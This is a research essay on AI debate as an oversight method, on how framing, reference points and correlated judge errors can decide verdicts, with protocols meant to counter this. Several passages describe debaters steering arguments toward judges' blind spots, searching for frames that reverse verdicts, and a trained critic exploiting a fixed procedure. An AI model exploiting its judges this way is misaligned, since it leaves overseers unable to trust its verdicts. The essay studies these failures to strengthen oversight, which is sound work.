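Adding a frame can remove a verdict but never create one, because each new frame gives the losing option another chance to be chosen. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of deciding the answer, as in Demaree-Cotton's illustration, only 11% of questions would still have a verdict after ten frames. Real frames overlap, so verdicts would probably disappear more slowly.

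Random mistakes have the same effect. Take the resident who prefers Q whatever the frame but picks it only 70% of the time. With five frames and one judgment under each, Q would win all five just 17% of the time. Designers can take a majority of several judgments under each frame instead:

| Judgments per frame | Total for five frames | Chance that Q wins under all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17% |
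| 11 | 55 | 67% |
| 25 | 125 | 92% |

That would be practical for an important question about a town, but not for each of the many thousands of debates in a training run.

The choice of frames can also decide the result. If debaters may add frames, the losing side will look for one that reverses the verdict, and on a close question it will usually find one. If the developers choose, they could include only frames in which P is the status quo, and residents with a weight of 0.5 would get a "robust" verdict for P. If a town council chooses, its own interests could affect the selection. It is probably best to publish the set of frames before the debate and let people on both sides object to it.

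Some frames can reasonably be excluded. Bernheim and Rangel allowed analysts to set aside choices where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, so a frame that leads residents to misread the scores can be excluded. One-sided descriptions should be excluded too, because almost any plan with a drawback will lose under a frame that mentions only the drawback, and few verdicts would hold across a set that included such frames. But neither reason applies to the two reference points, since residents understand the scores under both and both descriptions are complete.

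The result can be useful even without a verdict. The town would learn that residents who start from P prefer P and those who start from Q prefer Q. It could then openly discuss which starting point is fair, a question that would have stayed hidden if a judge had picked a winner.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Testing every frame is expensive, and an opponent could instead look for the weak point. Geoffrey Irving described a protocol of this kind in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the 2025 post from the AI Security Institute. It builds on the post's assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, called ε, and works as follows:

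1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks some questions as ones where the judge can't be trusted.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Bob may mark only a share ε of questions. If μ is the distribution from which questions come, the limit is Pr[*R*(*x*) = 1] ≤ ε for a question *x* drawn from μ.

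If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size. Bob's rewrites of answers stand in for the judge's unknown mistakes, so an argument that depends on one fragile answer fails.

Bob's rule covers far too many questions to write down. Irving proposes taking a snapshot of Bob at the start, nicknamed Cliff, and asking it about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps its answers consistent, and testing it on sample questions shows whether it marks too many. But Cliff would have to work out its whole strategy in advance.

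The guarantee also depends on μ. Suppose ε is 1% and μ covers the questions people ordinarily face. If fewer than one question in a hundred compares clean air with money, Bob can mark every such question, and Alice can't win any debate that depends on one. Wei Dai similarly commented on the post that the answers relevant to one computer program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob could rewrite every one. The protocol would then be safe but useless. If μ instead covers the questions that come up in trained debates, Bob can no longer mark everything relevant, but the designers must assume that judges do well on questions that debaters may have chosen because judges do badly on them.

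Dai also asked how to set ε without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers, which would give a rough estimate. Otherwise, he suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little. He admitted that this isn't a great option, because it sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

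On a value question, it is unclear which answers ε should count as errors. If an error is a departure from what the judge would say after more thought, Irving's larger teams may help with the health effects of dirty air, but they have no special knowledge of what clean air is worth to a resident. If an error is any answer that depends on the frame, ε can be large. With evenly spread weights, ε would be 38% for the choice between the town's plans, and few arguments would hold up against an opponent who could change that many answers. Designers could get a clear number by setting a standard, such as a simple count of points, and treating every departure from it as an error, but they would then be answering the value question themselves.

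The protocol would be more suitable if Bob could replace an answer only with one that the same judge, or a similar resident, actually gives under another frame in the agreed set. Alice would then win only if her argument held under all of those frames, so the verdict would be frame-robust. This would take fewer judgments than testing every frame, because Bob would choose the frame most likely to reverse the answer. The debate would still need an agreed set of frames, and a weak Bob might miss a frame that would reverse the answer.

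### Arguments that depend on too much

A newer protocol also penalizes fragile arguments but doesn't let Bob rewrite answers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob can then choose one to examine further or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a topic support it. If the claim is false but Alice says two-thirds of the papers support it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one at random from that two-thirds and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false statement. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him win by pointing out that her argument is this fragile.

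Deeper arguments require more repetitions of the debate. If each claim breaks down into smaller ones three times over, Bob's chance of finding the flaw in one debate can fall to 1 in 64, so designers would have to repeat the debate many times. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. A substantially better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at those answers.

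It makes sense to prefer broad support on value questions too, because a case for Q that rests on 66 of 99 considerations seems safer than one that rests on 50. But the guarantee treats the judge as a source of one correct answer to each question. A change of reference point can turn many gains into losses at once, and the majority is lost if 17 of the 66 considerations now count against Q. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, makes a more general objection: an argument that looks stable when errors are independent can fail when they occur together.

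### Juries

Putting the question to many judges is the oldest way to deal with individual mistakes, and Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote among their remedies for biased judges. The case for it comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who analyzed juries in 1785. *Accord* (2026), a paper on online arbitration, gives the formula. If each of *N* jurors independently has a probability *p* of being right, and *N* is odd, the majority is right with probability:

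Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*

Here C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *N*. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. When each juror is right only 40% of the time, those juries are right about 25% and 2% of the time. Adding jurors therefore makes the verdict more reliable only if each juror is right more often than not, and otherwise makes it less reliable.

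Debaters make the problem harder because they can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, made this point in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) and proposed juries as a partial remedy that works when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated.

A large jury can protect even against a debater who searches for the best trick, as long as different tricks work on different people. Suppose a debater can choose among 500 ways of putting its case, and each has a 10% chance of misleading any given juror. About 50 of them would work on a single judge. With five independent jurors, each has only a 0.9% chance of misleading the majority, but the chance that at least one of the 500 will work is still about 99%. With 21 independent jurors, that chance falls below 0.1%.

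Voudouris developed the argument further in a 2026 paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, that paper treats robustness against the worst claims a debater could reach as crucial. Carro and colleagues found the largest gains when human jurors voted, but they acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results concern average claims rather than the worst ones.

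Voting doesn't remove a bias that all the jurors share. Suppose residents favor Q by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a frame shifts everyone 2 points toward P. Without the frame, a juror drawn from these residents has a 63% chance of voting for Q, and a jury of 101 would choose Q more than 99% of the time. With the frame, the same percentages apply to P. Voting averages out the differences between jurors, but the frame moves them all in the same direction, so the jury is more likely than a single juror to reach the verdict the frame favors.

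Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel of AI judges has. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The panel was right 72% of the time instead of the 94% predicted under independence, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

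Kohli could measure this because each item had a correct answer, defined as the majority view of 100 people. That definition is sensible for a question about what a sentence means. But if all 100 people had read a value question in the same frame, the correct answer would reflect their shared bias, and a judge who resisted the frame would be marked wrong.

Weighting votes has a similar weakness. Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to better judges, identified partly by how well they agree with a majority vote. If a frame moves most jurors, those who ignore it will disagree with the majority and lose influence. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds is more promising, but even a small correlation between their errors matters. If each juror is wrong 30% of the time and the correlation is only 0.1, the bound in the forum post on correlated evidence allows the majority of a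 very large jury to be wrong up to 34% of the time, compared with 30% for a single juror.

Juries are more useful when designers give different jurors different frames and report each group's votes separately. Suppose 20 jurors start from P and 20 from Q. If the first group votes 18 to 2 for P and the second votes 18 to 2 for Q, the combined total is a tie, and the reference point explains nearly all the disagreement. If each group splits 10 to 10, the combined total is the same, but the residents really do disagree. Even separate counts reveal only the biases caused by features the designers thought to vary. If every version of the debate includes the child with asthma, both groups can give that child too much weight, and the counts would not show it.

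## Protocols that help the judge form a considered view

Comparing verdicts across frames and judges can show that a result depends on how the debaters described the options, but it does little to help a judge who has never weighed clean air against household budgets. Such a judge will form a preference during the debate, and other remedies aim to help them form it carefully.

### Building a value in steps

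Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) set out a method of this kind in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, the paper that compared survey designers to architects. They thought people have strong values about nature but don't hold them as sums of money. In an earlier experiment they describe, people rated the seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes as a multiple of a standard loss to society. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, yet both groups gave nearly the same multiples. For a death caused by alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900.

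A single overall question also lets people overlook much of what they are valuing. Toronto residents, for example, would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in one small area of Ontario as in all of the province's lakes. Gregory and colleagues proposed breaking the question into parts that people can answer:

1. An analyst gets the facts from experts, then asks small groups of affected people which consequences matter to them. The result is a list of everything of value at stake, each item with its own measure, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
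2. People score the possible outcomes on each measure from 0 to 100. They then say how much a full swing on one scale is worth compared with a full swing on another.
3. The analyst combines the scores and weights into a total for each option, usually by adding.
4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which changes would alter the result.

The second step includes consistency checks. Someone who says that a swing on scale A is worth two on scale B, and that a swing on B is worth four on C, should agree that a swing on A is worth eight on C.

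Suppose a resident says that a full swing in clean air, from 0 to 10, is worth the same as a full swing in household budgets. Each gets half the weight, and plan Q wins by half a point. The analyst then adds a third item, quiet streets. The resident says that a swing in clean air is worth twice as much as one in quiet streets, and one in household budgets is worth one and a half times as much. These answers make clean air worth a third more than household budgets. Its share of their combined weight rises to 0.57, and P wins by 0.3 points.

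The resident can now reconsider the conflicting answers. If they can only place the weight between 0.50 and 0.57, the fourth step shows that their values don't yet settle the choice, because the result changes at 0.545.

Gregory and colleagues proposed the method but knew of no survey of this kind that had used it. They cited some early evidence that it reduces disagreement between polarized groups, and said more research was needed.

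### A debate that follows the steps

Designers could make a debate follow the same sequence, with different rules for each stage:

| Stage | What the debaters may do | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| List | Propose considerations and object to duplicates | Approves one list for both plans |
| Score | Dispute the facts | Scores each plan on each item |
| Weigh | Point out answers that conflict | Sets the weights and resolves conflicts |
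| Total | Show which changes would reverse the result | Confirms the weights or revises them |

The scoring stage suits debate best, because an opponent can expose a false claim about the air or the budget. The rule for what debaters may say in the third stage matters more. If they may argue freely about weights, P's debater can keep describing the child with asthma until the judge gives clean air enough weight for P to win. If they may say nothing, the judge misses arguments that might have changed their mind for good reasons. A compromise is to let debaters point out conflicts between the judge's answers and nothing else. In the example above, P's debater would mention quiet streets, which Q's debater has no reason to bring up, and the judge could check the arithmetic.

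A debater could still try to get more weight for clean air by splitting it into three items: asthma, visibility and smell. With only two plans and two items, the question about weights can also become the original choice. Asking whether five more points of clean air are worth more than six more points for household budgets is the same as asking whether the resident prefers P or Q. The judge should therefore compare whole scales and include other items.

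Describing both swings as improvements would keep loss aversion from affecting the weights. If loss aversion is part of what the resident values, this has the same drawback as averaging over reference points.

### Listing, justifying and comparing

Psychologists have tested simpler ways to make people think before they choose. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 students three hypothetical choices between medical treatments. The wording affected the comparison group's choices in two of the three cases. Students who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment showed no framing effect in either of those cases.

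A similar experiment had less encouraging results. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, asked 63 younger adults and 61 older ones to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Half of them listed advantages and disadvantages first, while the others answered questions about stress, dental care and fitness. The table shows how many percentage points more popular surgery was when the wording mentioned survival than when it mentioned deaths:

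| Participants | How the odds appeared | Gap without listing | Gap with listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Cumulative | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| Younger | Period by period | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Younger | Life expectancy | 6.2 | 17.5 |
| Older | Cumulative | −0.5 | 44.7 |
| Older | Period by period | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Older | Life expectancy | 23.3 | 17.1 |

Among younger adults, the two large gaps shrank and were no longer statistically significant. But each percentage comes from only about 15 people, so chance could easily explain the change. Among older adults, listing reasons did not help, and in one format a large gap appeared where there had been none. People who have just read a frame may list only the reasons it brings to mind. Query theory suggests having half of the judges start with reasons for P and the other half with reasons for Q.

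Asking people to justify their choices seems to do less. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 365 Princeton students up to seven framing problems each and told half to explain their answers briefly. The wording had a clear effect in all seven problems. Explaining made a significant difference in only one, a choice between surgery and radiation, where the framing effect appeared only among students who gave reasons. Students whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy hard thinking were just as susceptible to framing as the rest.

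Earlier studies had found conflicting results on whether justifying a choice reduces framing effects. In one of the more favorable studies, by Sieck and Yates, justification reduced the framing effect in the disease problem, but only after people had spent 50 minutes thinking about the problem, and a gap of 18 points still remained.

In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir showed 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. 72% chose the same program both times, but the version students saw first strongly influenced their choice, so this consistency may not reflect a stable preference. Of those who began with lives saved, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who began with deaths, a gap of 32 points. Comparing the same students' answers to the two versions gives a gap of only about 14 points, apparently because many recognized the problem and repeated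 their first answer.

Asking one judge to decide under each frame in turn can therefore make a verdict look less affected by framing than it is. It is better to show the judge both descriptions before asking for any answer, as Druckman did. Woodhead describes a 1999 experiment on drug choices by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein, in which seeing two presentations before choosing also reduced the framing effect. But LeBoeuf and Shafir doubted that people usually merge two frames into one view. They compared seeing both frames to looking at a drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions.

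Statistical training may reduce some framing effects. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect* (2020), medical students and residents in Argentina showed smaller effects on several kinds of problem after instruction in probability and sampling. Effects from describing a single feature positively or negatively were among the hardest to remove. Such training can help a judge see that saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, but it doesn't establish whether P or Q is the right starting point for the town.

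Caring more about the outcome does not reliably protect the judge either. According to *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect*, feeling more involved strengthened the framing effect in emotional choices about human lives and weakened it in choices people approached rationally. So a debater who makes the judge care more about the child with asthma could make the judge more susceptible to the debater's wording.

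Judges could also get a more specific warning. In *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects*, Baumer, Polletta and colleagues (2016) worked on highlighting the framing in political texts about climate change. In a debate transcript, a separate AI model could mark phrases such as "gives up half of the clean air". Highlighting would be less useful when every word is neutral and the frame comes from the choice of starting point.

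### Deliberation in groups

In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small moderated groups, and questions experts who disagree. The participants then take the survey again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had time and good information, which is close to the considered view that a debate judge needs.

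In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean studied how these events change people's rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the farther it is from their favorite. Suppose a town could charge households $0, $10 or $30 a month for cleaner air. A resident who ranks $30 first and $10 second fits the pattern, but one who ranks $30 first and $0 second does not.

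Suppose the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter ranks options lower the farther they are from that voter's favorite in either direction. Majority votes between pairs of options then can't form a cycle, and with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite beats every alternative. List and colleagues found that deliberation moved groups' rankings closer to fitting such a line, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants became more likely to share an understanding of what they disagreed about, though they generally did not come to agree on the best option.

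This would help a town whose residents judge debates between several pairs of plans, since their verdicts would be less likely to contradict each other. But a shared understanding can come from a shared frame. If the briefing booklet presents the question as how much to spend, residents may all arrange the plans by cost, and their rankings will look orderly even if they have stopped discussing quiet streets.

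The composition of the group matters too. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, notes that groups can reach different results from individuals who deliberate alone, and cites a 2007 study by David Schkade and colleagues in which people from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discussed political issues with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative.

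A random sample, like the mixed groups in Druckman's experiment, usually avoids this problem. But if everyone in a town has lived with P for years, a random sample of residents would include nobody who starts from Q. The organizers would have to bring in people from a town that has Q, or at least have a moderator present Q as the starting point.

### Changing the question

The designers of a procedure can also influence preferences, as an experiment on RLHF shows. Developers who use RLHF have to make an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's choices to fit the assumption. Participants compared short routes in a delivery game, where they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

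One assumption is that people prefer the route that collects more points. Another is that they prefer the route with less regret, meaning that its moves are closer in value to the best available ones. The two differ in a lottery, where winning is better than losing if only the outcome counts, but buying the ticket may have been a poor decision either way.

The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules and then varied the way they asked for preferences:

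| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Choices moved clearly toward whichever number people saw |
| Taught people to compare routes by points or by regret, with a matching question | 10 | Choices moved clearly toward the method taught |
| Changed only the question | 9 | A small shift, significant for points but not for regret |

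The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To direct attention to points, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To direct it to regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. They wanted to change only how people expressed their values. In most conditions, a model trained on the resulting choices learned the game's true scoring rules better.

Such training has limits. When people learned a method in one game and then judged routes in another, the points method carried over but the regret method did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people. The step-by-step method could also tire a judge who has to weigh a dozen items before reading a debate.

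The wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to a third measure, the expected result from that point on. Choices did not shift significantly toward that measure, but they did shift significantly toward regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could tell whether a change helped because they had supplied the scoring rules themselves, but nobody can supply the correct weight for clean air. If a town asks residents which plan has better immediate outcomes, they may think of next month's bills and choose Q. If it asks which plan reflects better decision-making, they may think of their children's lungs and choose P. Both questions sound reasonable, so whoever chooses the question could decide a close debate.

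### The procedure as a frame

If the question can decide the result, a careful procedure may only replace the debater's frame with the designer's. Hill's article supports this worry, since it treats procedure, along with description and context, as shaping preferences. Hill does not conclude that constructed preferences are irrational, because she thinks people often have good reason not to have a complete ranking. But if the procedure helps form the preference, designers can't defend it by claiming that it merely measures an existing one.

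Gregory and colleagues accepted that every way of asking, including their own, affects the answer. Their method also deliberately leaves out some considerations. People may feel worse about a polluted lake if a careless company caused the damage than if a natural event did, but US law treated blame as irrelevant to the amount owed, so the analyst could exclude it. Some people find it repugnant to put numbers on such values, and a resident who thinks clean air is a right has no obvious way to say so on a scale from 0 to 10.

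The length of a scale can matter as much as its label. With equal weights, the original scales give Q 7.5 points and P 7. Suppose the designers shorten the clean-air scale to run only from the worse plan to the better one, so that Q scores 0 on it and P scores 10. A swing on this scale now covers half as much clean air, so its weight should fall. A resident who doesn't notice the change and still weights both scales equally would favor P by 7 points to 5.

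Gregory and colleagues answered that their method leaves a record. Anyone can see which items the analyst included and how much weight each received, whereas a single answer about willingness to pay shows little about what the person was considering. A debate that followed the steps would also leave a record, so someone who thinks the source of the pollution matters could see that it was missing from the list and object before the debate began.

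Fixing the procedure in advance also prevents debaters from changing the scales after learning how a judge reacts, or introducing a new standard when they are losing. In self-play, the same rules would apply to a model whichever side it argued. The designers would still have influence, but they would usually have less reason than a debater to favor a particular plan, and the town could require them to publish the procedure before anyone knew which plan it favored. Even the designers may not foresee the effects of their wording, so they would also need to test it on residents first, ideally alongside a rival version written by supporters of the other plan.

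Over thousands of debates, a model could learn to exploit a fixed procedure through its choice of which items to propose and which conflicts to point out, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to write at length until the researchers set a word limit. Designers could similarly revise the procedure between training runs if they found debaters exploiting it, as long as it stayed fixed within each debate. Residents could help by contesting the rules, but they are more likely to notice a missing item than a scale that starts at the wrong number.
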